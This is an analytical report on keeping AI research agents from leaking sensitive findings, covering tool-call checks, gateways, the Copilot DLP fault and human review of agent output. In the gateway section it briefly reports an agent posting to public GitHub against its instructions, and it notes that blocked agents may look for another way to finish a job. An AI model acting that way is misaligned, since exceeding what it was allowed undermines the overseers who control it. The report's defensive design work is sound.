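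The company can also keep fewer complete copies of a finding. At RAND's third level, software assembles sensitive components only when a job needs them, then removes or restricts the assembled version. The company could keep the sensitive rows of the settings file in a separate store, add them to the ordinary settings when a run starts, and delete them from the cluster when the run ends.

### Checking each tool call

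The software that runs the agent can check every tool call before carrying it out and inspect the result before passing it to the agent. The table shows how it might treat five calls in a session that has already read material labeled Highly restricted: HERON.

| Tool call | Response |
|---|---|
| Draw a chart from the run's metrics | Allow, and give the chart the session's label |
| Print the training program's startup settings, which include an access key | Mask the key in the result |
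| Copy 300 HERON files into a new HERON directory | Allow, and alert the compartment's owner |
| Search the web for results on filtering near-duplicates from halfway | Block, and point the agent to the local copy of the literature |
| Send the data team a note that includes the starting point | Block, and ask the researcher to approve a sanitized version |

The last two blocks give the agent a permitted way to continue. Without one, it may repeat the call or try another way to finish the job. After several blocks in one session, the software should pause the agent and notify the researcher. The agent's account should never have permission to change the rules that apply to it.

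Alerts are less useful for agents than for employees because often nobody is watching. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* cites a 2026 EY survey of senior AI executives at large US companies. Of those whose companies use AI agents, 85% said some of their systems act without real-time human involvement. This is a bigger problem for outgoing messages, where an alert needs an immediate response, than for copies inside HERON, where it can wait until morning.

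The checks also have to be fast. At 4.4 seconds each, language-model checks would add about 37 minutes to a job with 500 tool calls. Simple rules based on the tool, the destination and the session's label run in a fraction of a second and can be enough to check most calls, so the model only has to read text that is about to be sent to a new destination.

Slow and failed checks become a problem at this volume. If one check in 1,000 fails to answer, the chance that a job with 500 calls hits at least one failure is

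1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

If the software blocks every unanswered call, about 39% of jobs will stop at some point. One retry cuts that to about 0.05% if failures are independent, but they often aren't, because an overloaded checking service fails for everyone at once. The retry should therefore come after a short delay. If the software instead lets unanswered calls through, a company with a million calls a day would have about 1,000 unchecked calls on an ordinary day and far more during an outage.

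Whether a tool call has to wait for a check can depend on what the call does. A plotting script on a machine without network access can run unchecked, because its output will still get the session's label. Calls that open restricted files or send data should wait for a check. Data that a tool returns without a label can take the default label of the system it came from, such as Public for an outside web page and Restricted for the experiment tracker. If the session's label is lost, for example when the agent software restarts, the software should assume the strictest label on any data the account could have read.

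### Pushes, packages, web requests and messages

The last check happens at a gateway, a server that all outgoing traffic must pass through. RAND's third level includes DLP software that monitors this traffic and blocks or quarantines transfers as needed. Each kind of traffic needs slightly different treatment.

| Traffic | What the gateway checks | Usual response | If a label is missing | If the check times out |
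|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code push | Every commit, commit message and branch name against the repository's label | Block | Hold the push until the labeler has run | Reject, and let the agent retry |
| Package upload | Whether a person has approved the release | Block | Block | Block |
| Web request | The site against an approved list, and the text of the request | Block, or mask credentials | Use the session's label | Cancel, and let the agent retry |
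| Message | The text and attachments against each recipient's clearance | Hold for a person, or mask credentials and send | Use the session's label | Hold, and tell the researcher |

Code pushes and package uploads should be blocked rather than masked, because other people can copy the material within minutes and masking part of a program usually breaks it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. A company that relies on such instructions should also deny the agent's account permission to post there.

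Web requests are harder to control because agents often need them to read documentation or download software. RAND's second level adds a service that blocks address lookups for known malicious sites. At the third level, staff who work with insights can reach only approved sites. The company also reviews each outside software package and locks it to one version, which reduces the need for new downloads. At the fourth level, the systems that run the most sensitive work have no connection to the public internet, so an agent on them needs a local copy of everything it uses, including the papers it searches.

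Alerting is the weakest response at the gateway, but it is a good way to introduce a rule. If a new blocking rule wrongly flags 2% of harmless transfers, a job that makes 50 of them has about a 64% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. The company can run the rule in alert-only mode for two weeks, correct its errors, and then switch it to blocking. Someone should set the date for the switch in advance, or the rule may stay in alert-only mode.

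### Watching traffic between compartments

Some leaks happen inside the company and never reach the outer gateway, so RAND's third level includes monitoring of flows between compartments. The software marks each cross-compartment read, write and export in the logs, collects the logs in one place and looks for unusual patterns. Repeated copying from several compartments to a single destination must trigger an alert and a review.

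Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that this makes a thief's job much harder, because the series of requests is a warning sign even if each request looks reasonable. But a lead agent that collects reports from agents on four projects produces the same pattern. If the company allows such agents to work across compartments, the monitor will raise alerts constantly. It's simpler to give each compartment its own lead agent, so that any collection across compartments is rare enough to investigate.

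This monitoring mostly produces alerts and complements the blocks at each system. A transfer without a compartment label should count as a cross-compartment transfer until someone identifies it. The company should treat an interruption in the logs as an incident, because a monitor that receives no records finds no violations.

### The Copilot fault of January and February 2026

The Copilot rule that hid the Project Bunny email failed for some Microsoft customers in early 2026. Copilot Chat summarized emails labeled confidential even though the customers had configured a DLP policy to prevent it. Microsoft tracked the fault as advisory CW1226324. The most detailed account is The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*.

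| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 21 | The start date that Microsoft later gave for the fault |
| February 3 | Microsoft issues the advisory, identifies a "code issue" and begins deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem |
| February 10 | Microsoft says the fix is rolling out, and about this time adds the January start date |
| Mid-February | The news site BleepingComputer reports the fault, which had gone largely unnoticed |
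| February 18 | Microsoft says it is contacting a subset of affected users |
| February 19 | Some users have confirmed that the fix works, but Microsoft is still monitoring its spread |
| February 20 | The fix has reached most affected environments |

The code error let Copilot pick up emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. The first alert described the problem as Copilot "improperly summarizing" email, and The Stack suggests that this wording is why few people noticed. The advisory text quoted by Windows Central was clearer because it mentioned both the sensitivity label and the DLP policy.

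Sources disagree about what happened on January 21. Office365ITPros says customers first reported the problem that day, while The Stack says it is unclear whether the date refers to the first reports or to an update that broke the rule. Either way, the fault existed for at least 13 days before the advisory. TechInformed notes that Microsoft did not disclose in its incident notices when the defect entered the software, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

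The known harm is limited. Microsoft said users had written the emails themselves, nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see, and its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, an incident entry with text marked as AI-generated, calls the fault a violation of privacy rights. That seems too strong if users saw only summaries of their own mail. But Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left customers' organizations or crossed boundaries inside them. A company may also have promised a client that no AI system would process certain emails, and the fault would have broken that promise even if nobody else read them.

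The same fault could do more damage with a research agent, because the content of any restricted email it summarizes in a report can reach every reader. The software that tracks labels should therefore record what the agent actually received. If it relies on the exclusion rule instead, the report's label will be too low when the rule fails.

### Testing the enforcement

During the Copilot fault, the email had the right label and the right policy was in place, so an administrator could find the fault only by asking Copilot for something it should have refused. Office365ITPros points out that sent mail is an obvious place to test such a rule, since confidential messages routinely end up there.

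A company can run such tests automatically. Staff plant harmless made-up files, and a script tries to read, copy and send them using an ordinary agent account. Staff label these files by hand, unlike the planted documents that test the labeler, so a failure points to the enforcement software. Four labels, ten storage locations and eight ways of sending data make 320 combinations. Testing them all at five seconds each takes about 27 minutes, so the script can run every night. A nightly test that covered sent mail would probably have caught the Copilot fault within a day.

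Each test needs a matching file that should get through. Otherwise a broken network connection, which blocks everything, will look like perfect enforcement. The script should also confirm that someone received the alert and that the log recorded the attempt. In a separate test environment, staff can switch off the label and checking services to see whether transfers wait as they should.

The company should run these tests after every update, including updates by its suppliers. One successful test after a fix may not be enough, because large providers update their servers gradually. If a tenth of the servers still have the faulty code and each request goes to a random server, a single test will pass 90% of the time. It takes 29 passes in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than a tenth of the servers are faulty.

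RAND's fourth level adds independent assessors for each compartment, who look for misconfigurations, unintended access paths and workflows that weaken the boundaries. The company tracks their findings until they are fixed, and reassessments verify the fixes. Basic mistakes deserve attention well before that level, because the experts RAND consulted rated misconfigured systems and exposed credentials as feasible openings for attackers of every ability, including amateurs.

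### How often DLP stops a leak

Survey results suggest that DLP often fails to stop serious leaks. Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), produced with the DLP vendor Jazz, surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. IT Brew reports that DLP blocked only 16% of reported detections before data left, and that companies caught just over a third of incidents afterwards.

The Cloud Security Alliance's summary defines the 16% more narrowly, as the share of respondents with a data loss who said that DLP had blocked their most significant incident before data left the organization. A company whose software blocks a hundred careless transfers a month, but which has never had a serious incident, would not count toward that figure. The figure means that blocking was rare in the incidents people remember as their worst, not that DLP misses 84% of all attempts. Respondents were describing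 their own incidents, and the sponsor sells a product it advertises as "DLP that works", so an independent count might give a different result.

Only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report on the sensitive data their employees had sent to generative AI tools, although they selected these tools as a risk more often than any other. The Cloud Security Alliance names false positives and pressure from business teams as limits on enforcement, which is consistent with the calculations of wrongful blocks. Companies that can't tolerate interruptions from blocking tend to use alerts instead, which usually arrive too late to stop the data from being sent.

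Dedicated controls for AI are even less common. In Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), a vendor's survey of 459 respondents, 64% of organizations had AI in production and 27% enforced AI-specific DLP with technical controls, so fewer than half of those with AI in production had such controls.

Older DLP products struggle with agents because they were designed for people who download information and then share it, according to Gartner analyst Andrew Bales, quoted in IT Brew. An agent can instead connect directly to a data source through a common interface. Bales recommends adding controls closer to the data, such as restricting which people and AI systems can reach a given environment. This supports enforcing as much as possible when the agent logs in and opens files, because the gateway has to recognize the finding in whatever form the agent has given it.

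### DLP products for agents

Vendors now sell DLP software designed for agents. According to Help Net Security, Bedrock Data's Agent DLP can run inside coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, at gateways that relay requests to models, or in the software that runs the agents. It infers the purpose of the user's request, then checks each action against that purpose, earlier actions and the company's written policy. Depending on the policy, it alerts the security team, masks data or blocks the action.

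The product also reviews the session as a whole. In the vendor's example, a name, a date of birth and a medical diagnosis may each be harmless alone. The software masks one of them so that the three never appear together, even if they arrive in separate steps. Customers can define their own categories of sensitive data, so a research company could probably add the combinations of facts named in its classification guide.

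Inferring the purpose could reduce false alarms. If the researcher asks for a chart, the agent should need to read metrics but not send messages. But the software can infer the wrong purpose, and research jobs often change direction after a surprising result. Bedrock Data's chief executive also said that in early deployments the riskiest activity often matched no existing policy. If so, a company will learn a lot from watching its agents before it writes rules.

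Cloudflare's DLP works mainly on network traffic. It can apply Microsoft Purview's sensitivity labels to outgoing traffic, and it analyzes prompts to AI tools and the tools' answers. Customers can mark its detections as right or wrong, which Cloudflare says reduces false positives over time.

There is little public evidence of how well these products work. Bedrock Data promises minimal delay without giving a figure, and its announcement cites customers' praise but no detection rate, false-positive rate or outside test. Cloudflare displays ratings from the research firms Gartner and Forrester, but those assess broader security platforms and email protection, not how much sensitive text its DLP catches. Neither company makes claims about algorithmic insights specifically.

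A buyer can get better evidence by replaying a month of its own recorded tool calls through the product in alert-only mode, with planted findings and harmless look-alikes mixed in. The replay measures recall and false-positive rates for each type of call, and the time the checks add. If the product runs on the vendor's servers, the recordings should come from a project without secrets.

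## Reviewing and releasing output that people cannot read in full

With the error rates used to test the labeler, and 1% of files truly sensitive, the software flags about 8,850 of every 100,000 files. About 870 of those flags are correct and 7,980 are false alarms. At three minutes each, the flags from one day take 442 hours to read, which would occupy about 55 people reading for eight hours without a break. If reviewers manage five hours a day, the company needs 89 of them, all cleared to see its most valuable findings.

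### How a review queue grows

Each day 8,850 flags arrive, and 55 reviewers can clear 8,800 of them, so the team slowly falls behind. With 50 reviewers, the queue grows by 850 flags a day. After 250 working days it holds more than 212,000, and a new flag waits over five weeks if reviewers take the oldest first. The growth doesn't level off, because the number of new flags depends on how much the agents write, not on the length of the queue.

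Waits become long well before the work exceeds capacity. Flags arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others, and a reviewer can't use a quiet morning to get ahead on files that don't exist yet. Suppose one person reviews everything from a compartment, flags arrive at random, and review times vary widely around an average of three minutes. If *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that the flags take up, queueing theory gives

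average wait = 3 minutes × *u*/(1 − *u*).

| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes |
| 99% | About 5 hours |

Going from 90% to 99% means only a tenth more flags, but the wait becomes 11 times as long.

A larger team keeps waits shorter because someone is always about to finish. If 56 reviewers shared one queue and flags arrived only during working hours, the average wait would be about four minutes, even with reviewers busy 99% of the time. Compartments divide the reviewers into smaller groups, since each flag has to go to a person cleared for it. Agents also work at night. If flags arrived evenly around the clock and all 56 reviewers worked the same eight-hour shift, the average wait would be about eight hours.

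Reviewers who fall behind read faster. Twenty-five reviewers could clear the whole day's flags by spending 81 seconds on each. The queue would show no backlog, so the company would have to measure the reviewers' accuracy to find out how much it had dropped.

### What happened to code review when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier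 level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The rise in approvals without comment looks a lot like alert fatigue, in which people who see mostly harmless cases stop examining them, although He and colleagues measured the reviewers' load and not their attention.

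Code quality did not visibly suffer, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and that the company, which paid for unlimited AI tools, was an unusually favorable case. The result is even less reassuring for secrets. Bad code tends to break something, and then somebody reverses it, but the company gets no such signal when a tired reviewer releases a secret finding.

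An organization can measure how often reviewers recognize sensitive files by mixing planted documents into their queue as well as the labeler's. If the labeler flags 86.7% of sensitive files and reviewers recognize 80% of the ones they are shown, the whole system catches 0.867 × 0.8, or about 69%. Improving the labeler's test scores will not reveal the files that reviewers miss.

### Ways to cut the load

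The table shows how many reviewers, each working eight hours a day, a company would need for each shortcut. The assumptions in the middle column are invented, and the company should replace them with its own.

| Method | Assumption | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Read every flag | Three minutes each | 55 |
| Review by run | Three flags per affected run, five minutes per run | 31 |
| Remove duplicates | 40% of flags are copies | 33 |
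| Quarantine, with review on request | Colleagues ask for 5% of held files | 3 |
| Random audit | One flag in ten | 6 |
| Second model screens flags | Drops 90% of false alarms, keeps 95% of correct flags | 10 |

Reviewing by run saves time only if flags cluster. If the 8,850 flags fell at random on 10,000 runs of ten files each, about 60% of runs would contain one, and reading those runs at five minutes each would take longer than reading the flags separately. Where flags do cluster, the reviewer also sees related files on the same screen, such as a plotting script and a dependency list that together reveal a finding. However, single files get less attention. A person who reads the summary and skims the rest can easily overlook the one sensitive log line, or restrict all ten files because of one.

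Removing near duplicates is riskier than removing exact ones, which carries little risk, because two forty-row settings files may differ only in the row that contains the discovery. The software should show the reviewer the rows that differ. It should also treat identical files with different inherited labels as separate cases, because they have different audiences. When one review covers all the copies of a file, a wrong decision applies to every copy.

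Under quarantine by default, every flagged file stays restricted until somebody asks for it. This takes little review time because colleagues never want most files. But people can't ask for a file they don't know exists. An index that lists each held file's codeword and owner, without its title, helps with this. A discovery can also sit in quarantine without anyone adding it to the classification guide, so a person still has to look at the flags that the labeler marks as new.

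Governments have reviewed records on request for decades, and they also have backlogs. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a small group of researchers dominates appeals to the US panel that reviews classification decisions, and it recommends more money to clear the panel's backlog. The law gives agencies 20 working days to respond to freedom of information requests, but an overloaded office can protect itself by giving requesters little time to keep their requests open. According to the National Security Archive's *Clarify or Close* (2026), the Department of Energy found 92,823 pages for one of the archive's requests, above the department's threshold of 5,000. It gave the archive three business days to clarify the request or have it count as "voluntarily withdrawn". NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA* describes one federal office where a single person handles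 all requests.

Random audits cannot replace review of the flags. If people read one flag in ten and release the rest, they stop about 87 of the 867 sensitive files that the labeler caught. Audits are useful for checking whether another shortcut is working. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. If a quarter of the audited work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Audits on this scale can show whether a process fails often, but they would probably miss a rare leak.

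### Screening flags with a second model

If a second model drops 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the correct flags, about 800 false alarms and 820 correct flags remain. Reading them takes 81 hours, a day's work for about ten reviewers. About half of the remaining flags are correct, compared with one in ten before, so reviewers have more reason to read carefully.

Using the model lowers recall from 86.7% to about 82% (86.7% × 95%), so another 43 sensitive files a day get through without a person seeing them. At the earlier figure of $10 for each flag's review and delay, the model saves about $72,000 a day, which makes it worthwhile if a missed file costs less than about $1,700 on average. A missed one-page summary that contains a whole recipe probably costs more than that, so those summaries can go straight to a person.

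The 90% figure depends on the two models making different mistakes. An identical copy of the labeler would confirm every flag, right or wrong, so it would lose no correct flags but save no reviewer time. If the second model repeats half of the labeler's false alarms and drops 90% of the others, the company needs about 33 reviewers instead of ten. Shared mistakes do more damage when the second model searches the files that the labeler passed, because both models miss the same sensitive findings and their agreement makes the company more confident than it should be.

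A company can use its own test set to measure how often both models wrongly flag the same file. If the labeler wrongly flags 8% of harmless files and the second model wrongly flags 10%, both would wrongly flag 0.8% of them if their mistakes were independent. An overlap of 4% would mean that the second model repeats half of the labeler's false alarms. The tests on government deliberations are a reason for caution, since a critic and a judge built from the same small model made its results worse. Giving the second model different evidence, such as the list of files the agent read, should help more than giving it the same text with a new prompt.

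Vendors already sell this kind of screening. Help Net Security's *MIND AI DLP Agents automate DLP classification, investigations and remediation* describes software agents that investigate alerts, judge the reasons users give for overriding a block, and escalate cases that need human approval. MIND, the vendor, reports "near-zero false positives" and says the agents halve the investigation time per incident. A buyer should also ask how many true alerts the agents dismiss.

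### Who may lower a label

One trained reviewer with clearance for the compartment can correct a wrong label, such as a flag on a textbook training loop. But if the file does contain a finding, whoever is responsible for that finding should decide whether to downgrade it so that more people can see it.

| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Remove a label from a file that contains no finding | One cleared reviewer who did not request the run |
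| Share a sanitized version outside the compartment | The compartment's owner, after reading both versions |
| Lower the level of the finding itself | The owner and a second person, who also change the guide |
| Release anything to the public | A named official outside the project |

The *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) that the AI company Conjecture wrote for its own staff is stricter. Moving a project from secret to private requires the agreement of every member and of a coordinator who has access to all secrets. Making private information public again requires every member's agreement, plus that of a strong majority of trusted outsiders, because the company "cannot take it back". Unanimity suits a team of four, but a team of 20 would approve only 36% of reasonable requests if each person independently agreed to 95% of them.

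RAND's framework is closer to ordinary corporate practice. At its third level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for a documented approval process for every change to a compartment's access list, and regular checks that the list matches the actual permissions. The fourth level adds reviews of publications and of contact with the media.

Whoever decides whether to release the output should leave a record that another person can check later. The record for the sanitized summary of the near-duplicate experiment might look like this:

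| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | Hash of the exact version approved |
| Change | Highly restricted: HERON to Internal |
| Reason | Says only that the saving is larger on web text than on books |
| Guide entry | HERON filtering entry, third version |
| Read in full by | Head of pretraining research |
| AI assistance | Model and version, and the label it proposed |
| Related releases | Two earlier notes to the data team |
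| Next review | In six months |

The hash shows whether an agent edited the file after approval. The version of the guide lets the company list every release that relied on an entry it later finds was wrong. The list of related releases shows the next approver what the audience already knows.

An approver's name in the record doesn't prove that they understood the file. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, the company would pause any release that depends on the work. The same check would be quick for downgrades. An auditor could pick a few approvals each month and ask each approver what the file reveals and to whom.

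### Releasing one file or a whole collection

One reviewer can read a single file in full before it is released. But when a project ends and its 5,000 log files would be useful to the rest of the company, reading them all at three minutes each would take one reviewer more than six working weeks. The approver therefore has to judge the collection from a sample. If a random sample of 300 files contains nothing sensitive, up to about 1% of the collection, or 50 files, could still be sensitive (at 95% confidence).

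Bulk release also makes it easier to learn things by combining files. A reader with all 5,000 logs can compare the settings and scores and see which setting scored best, even if no single log shows it. The approver therefore has to consider what a competent person with a language model could learn from the whole set.

A company can reduce both risks by releasing collections of similar items, such as metrics from one kind of run, after removing everything that matches a fingerprint or a guide entry. It can also open a collection to one neighboring team for a month before opening it to the whole company. Public release deserves much more caution, because the company can't undo it if a later sample turns up sensitive material.

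### Government declassification backlogs

The United States has tried most of these methods on paper records. The Obama administration set up the National Declassification Center inside the National Archives. The center inherited about 400 million pages of records at least 25 years old, with a deadline of December 2013. *An Update from the National Declassification Center*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the center reviewed 18 million pages in 18 months, less than 5% of the total. At that rate, the rest would have taken about 32 years.

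The center then sped up. By June 2012 it had assessed 90% of the backlog and fully processed about half of the total. The Federation of American Scientists still expected it to miss the deadline. Referrals caused part of the delay, because every agency with information in a record has to review it. A company would have the same problem with files that inherit labels from several compartments, and could avoid some of the delay by letting one owner decide for all the compartments.

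Of the pages reviewed in the first 18 months, 92% were releasable, as were 82% of those fully processed by June 2012. The records were decades old by then, so officials may have been right to classify them originally. Still, the high release rates show how much harmless material can build up when pages stay restricted until someone decides to release them.

Release can depend more on whether somebody with authority wants it than on how long the material takes to read. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) urges the release of a 7,000-word summary of intelligence briefings that the 9/11 Commission prepared. It takes about half an hour to read, but it was still classified more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's wishes. By contrast, according to a vendor's blog post, Casepoint's *Federal Declassification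 Push*, the government released over 400,000 pages on the Kennedys and Martin Luther King Jr. less than five months after a presidential order in January 2025.

Congress has made release the default for some old records. Under the law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Promoting Efficient Declassification Review*, when a request turns up classified records more than 25 years old, the agency must have them reviewed and sent to the center for release unless its head stops the transfer. A company could similarly open a quarantined file to colleagues after a set number of months unless its owner objects.

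The Public Interest Declassification Board saw demonstrations of CIA tools that speed up parts of the release process, and heard about a university-affiliated laboratory that was testing AI models on real data. The board's report gives no accuracy figures for the tools or the models.

### Restricting or opening by default

Conjecture's policy makes any new technical project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities secret from the start. The argument for secrecy by default is especially strong for research agents, because a file may contain a finding that nobody has noticed yet, and a leak can't be undone.

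The *Data Classification Policy* of Human Made, a web agency, prefers the "internal" label wherever possible, so that colleagues can find and use each other's work. An agency has fewer secrets that would fit in a sentence, but restricting access does more harm in research. A company with 100 findings can pair them in 4,950 ways, and any pair might work better together than apart. If the company divides the findings evenly among five compartments and each researcher sees only one, the researchers can consider only 950 pairs between them, or 19%. Most pairs are useless, but nobody knows in advance which ones. RAND's study makes the same point about its fifth level, which bans working in more than one top compartment. The ban is especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine insights from several areas.

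Hidden results also cost money when another team repeats something like the failed filtering run. Delay gives people a reason to get around the rules. In a survey of 5,000 adults that IT Brew describes, 32% of those who use AI at work had shared sensitive information with an AI tool without their employer knowing, and 43% said their employer had not clearly explained what they could share. These figures don't show that strict labels lead to such sharing, though unclear labels probably make it worse.

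Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that most of the experts RAND consulted accepted both that strong security was needed and that it would reduce productivity. They disagreed about whether protecting particular insights was worth the lost productivity. That suggests choosing a default for each kind of output, as METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) does for its own methods and for unreleased models.

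Controls on agent output matter more at the company's boundary than inside it. Blocking everything that leaves until it has been cleared is worth the inconvenience, because outside release cannot be undone. Inside the company, I would open files by default unless the labeler flags them or they come from a compartmented project, and I would put an end date on every quarantine. This leaves the company more exposed to a dishonest employee, so it fits RAND's second security level better than its third. A company that expects insiders to steal will need stricter internal controls, which will slow research.

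### Whether an AI reviewer may release anything alone

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 39% to 46% of developers used AI to draft review comments that they then checked, and 13% to 23% let it post comments on its own. The results do not support the claim that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much code. But they are correlations, and a heavy review load may lead people to adopt AI review.

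The argument for letting an AI reviewer release files is that human review may be a formality. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore, and they argue that approving AI output without understanding it is meaningless. A person who clears a flag every 81 seconds adds little judgment. An AI reviewer at least reads the whole file, and the company can test it on thousands of examples overnight.

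However, a model repeats its mistakes. A tired reviewer may let one settings file through, but a model that doesn't understand why the halfway point matters will release every file that mentions it. A misleading comment that agents copy into their notes could fool the model in every compartment on the same day. There is also nobody to hold responsible, and a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite found that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision.

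Audits limit the damage only if they find mistakes quickly. Suppose an AI reviewer releases 1,000 files a day, five of them sensitive, and people check a random 50. The chance that the sample includes a sensitive file is about 23% a day, so it takes four or five days on average to find the first one, and by then more than 20 sensitive files are out. If the company waits a week between the AI's approval and the release, it will usually find the problem in time to cancel the releases.

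An AI reviewer can reasonably act alone where a mistake stays inside the company and somebody can reverse it. For example, it could clear a false alarm so that colleagues in the same compartment can open a plotting script, or release an exact copy of a file that a person has already approved for the same audience. However well it scores, it should not move a finding between compartments or send anything outside the company until the company has measured how often it misses sensitive content in real findings. At 82% recall, it would miss about 18% of that content, which is enough to measure.
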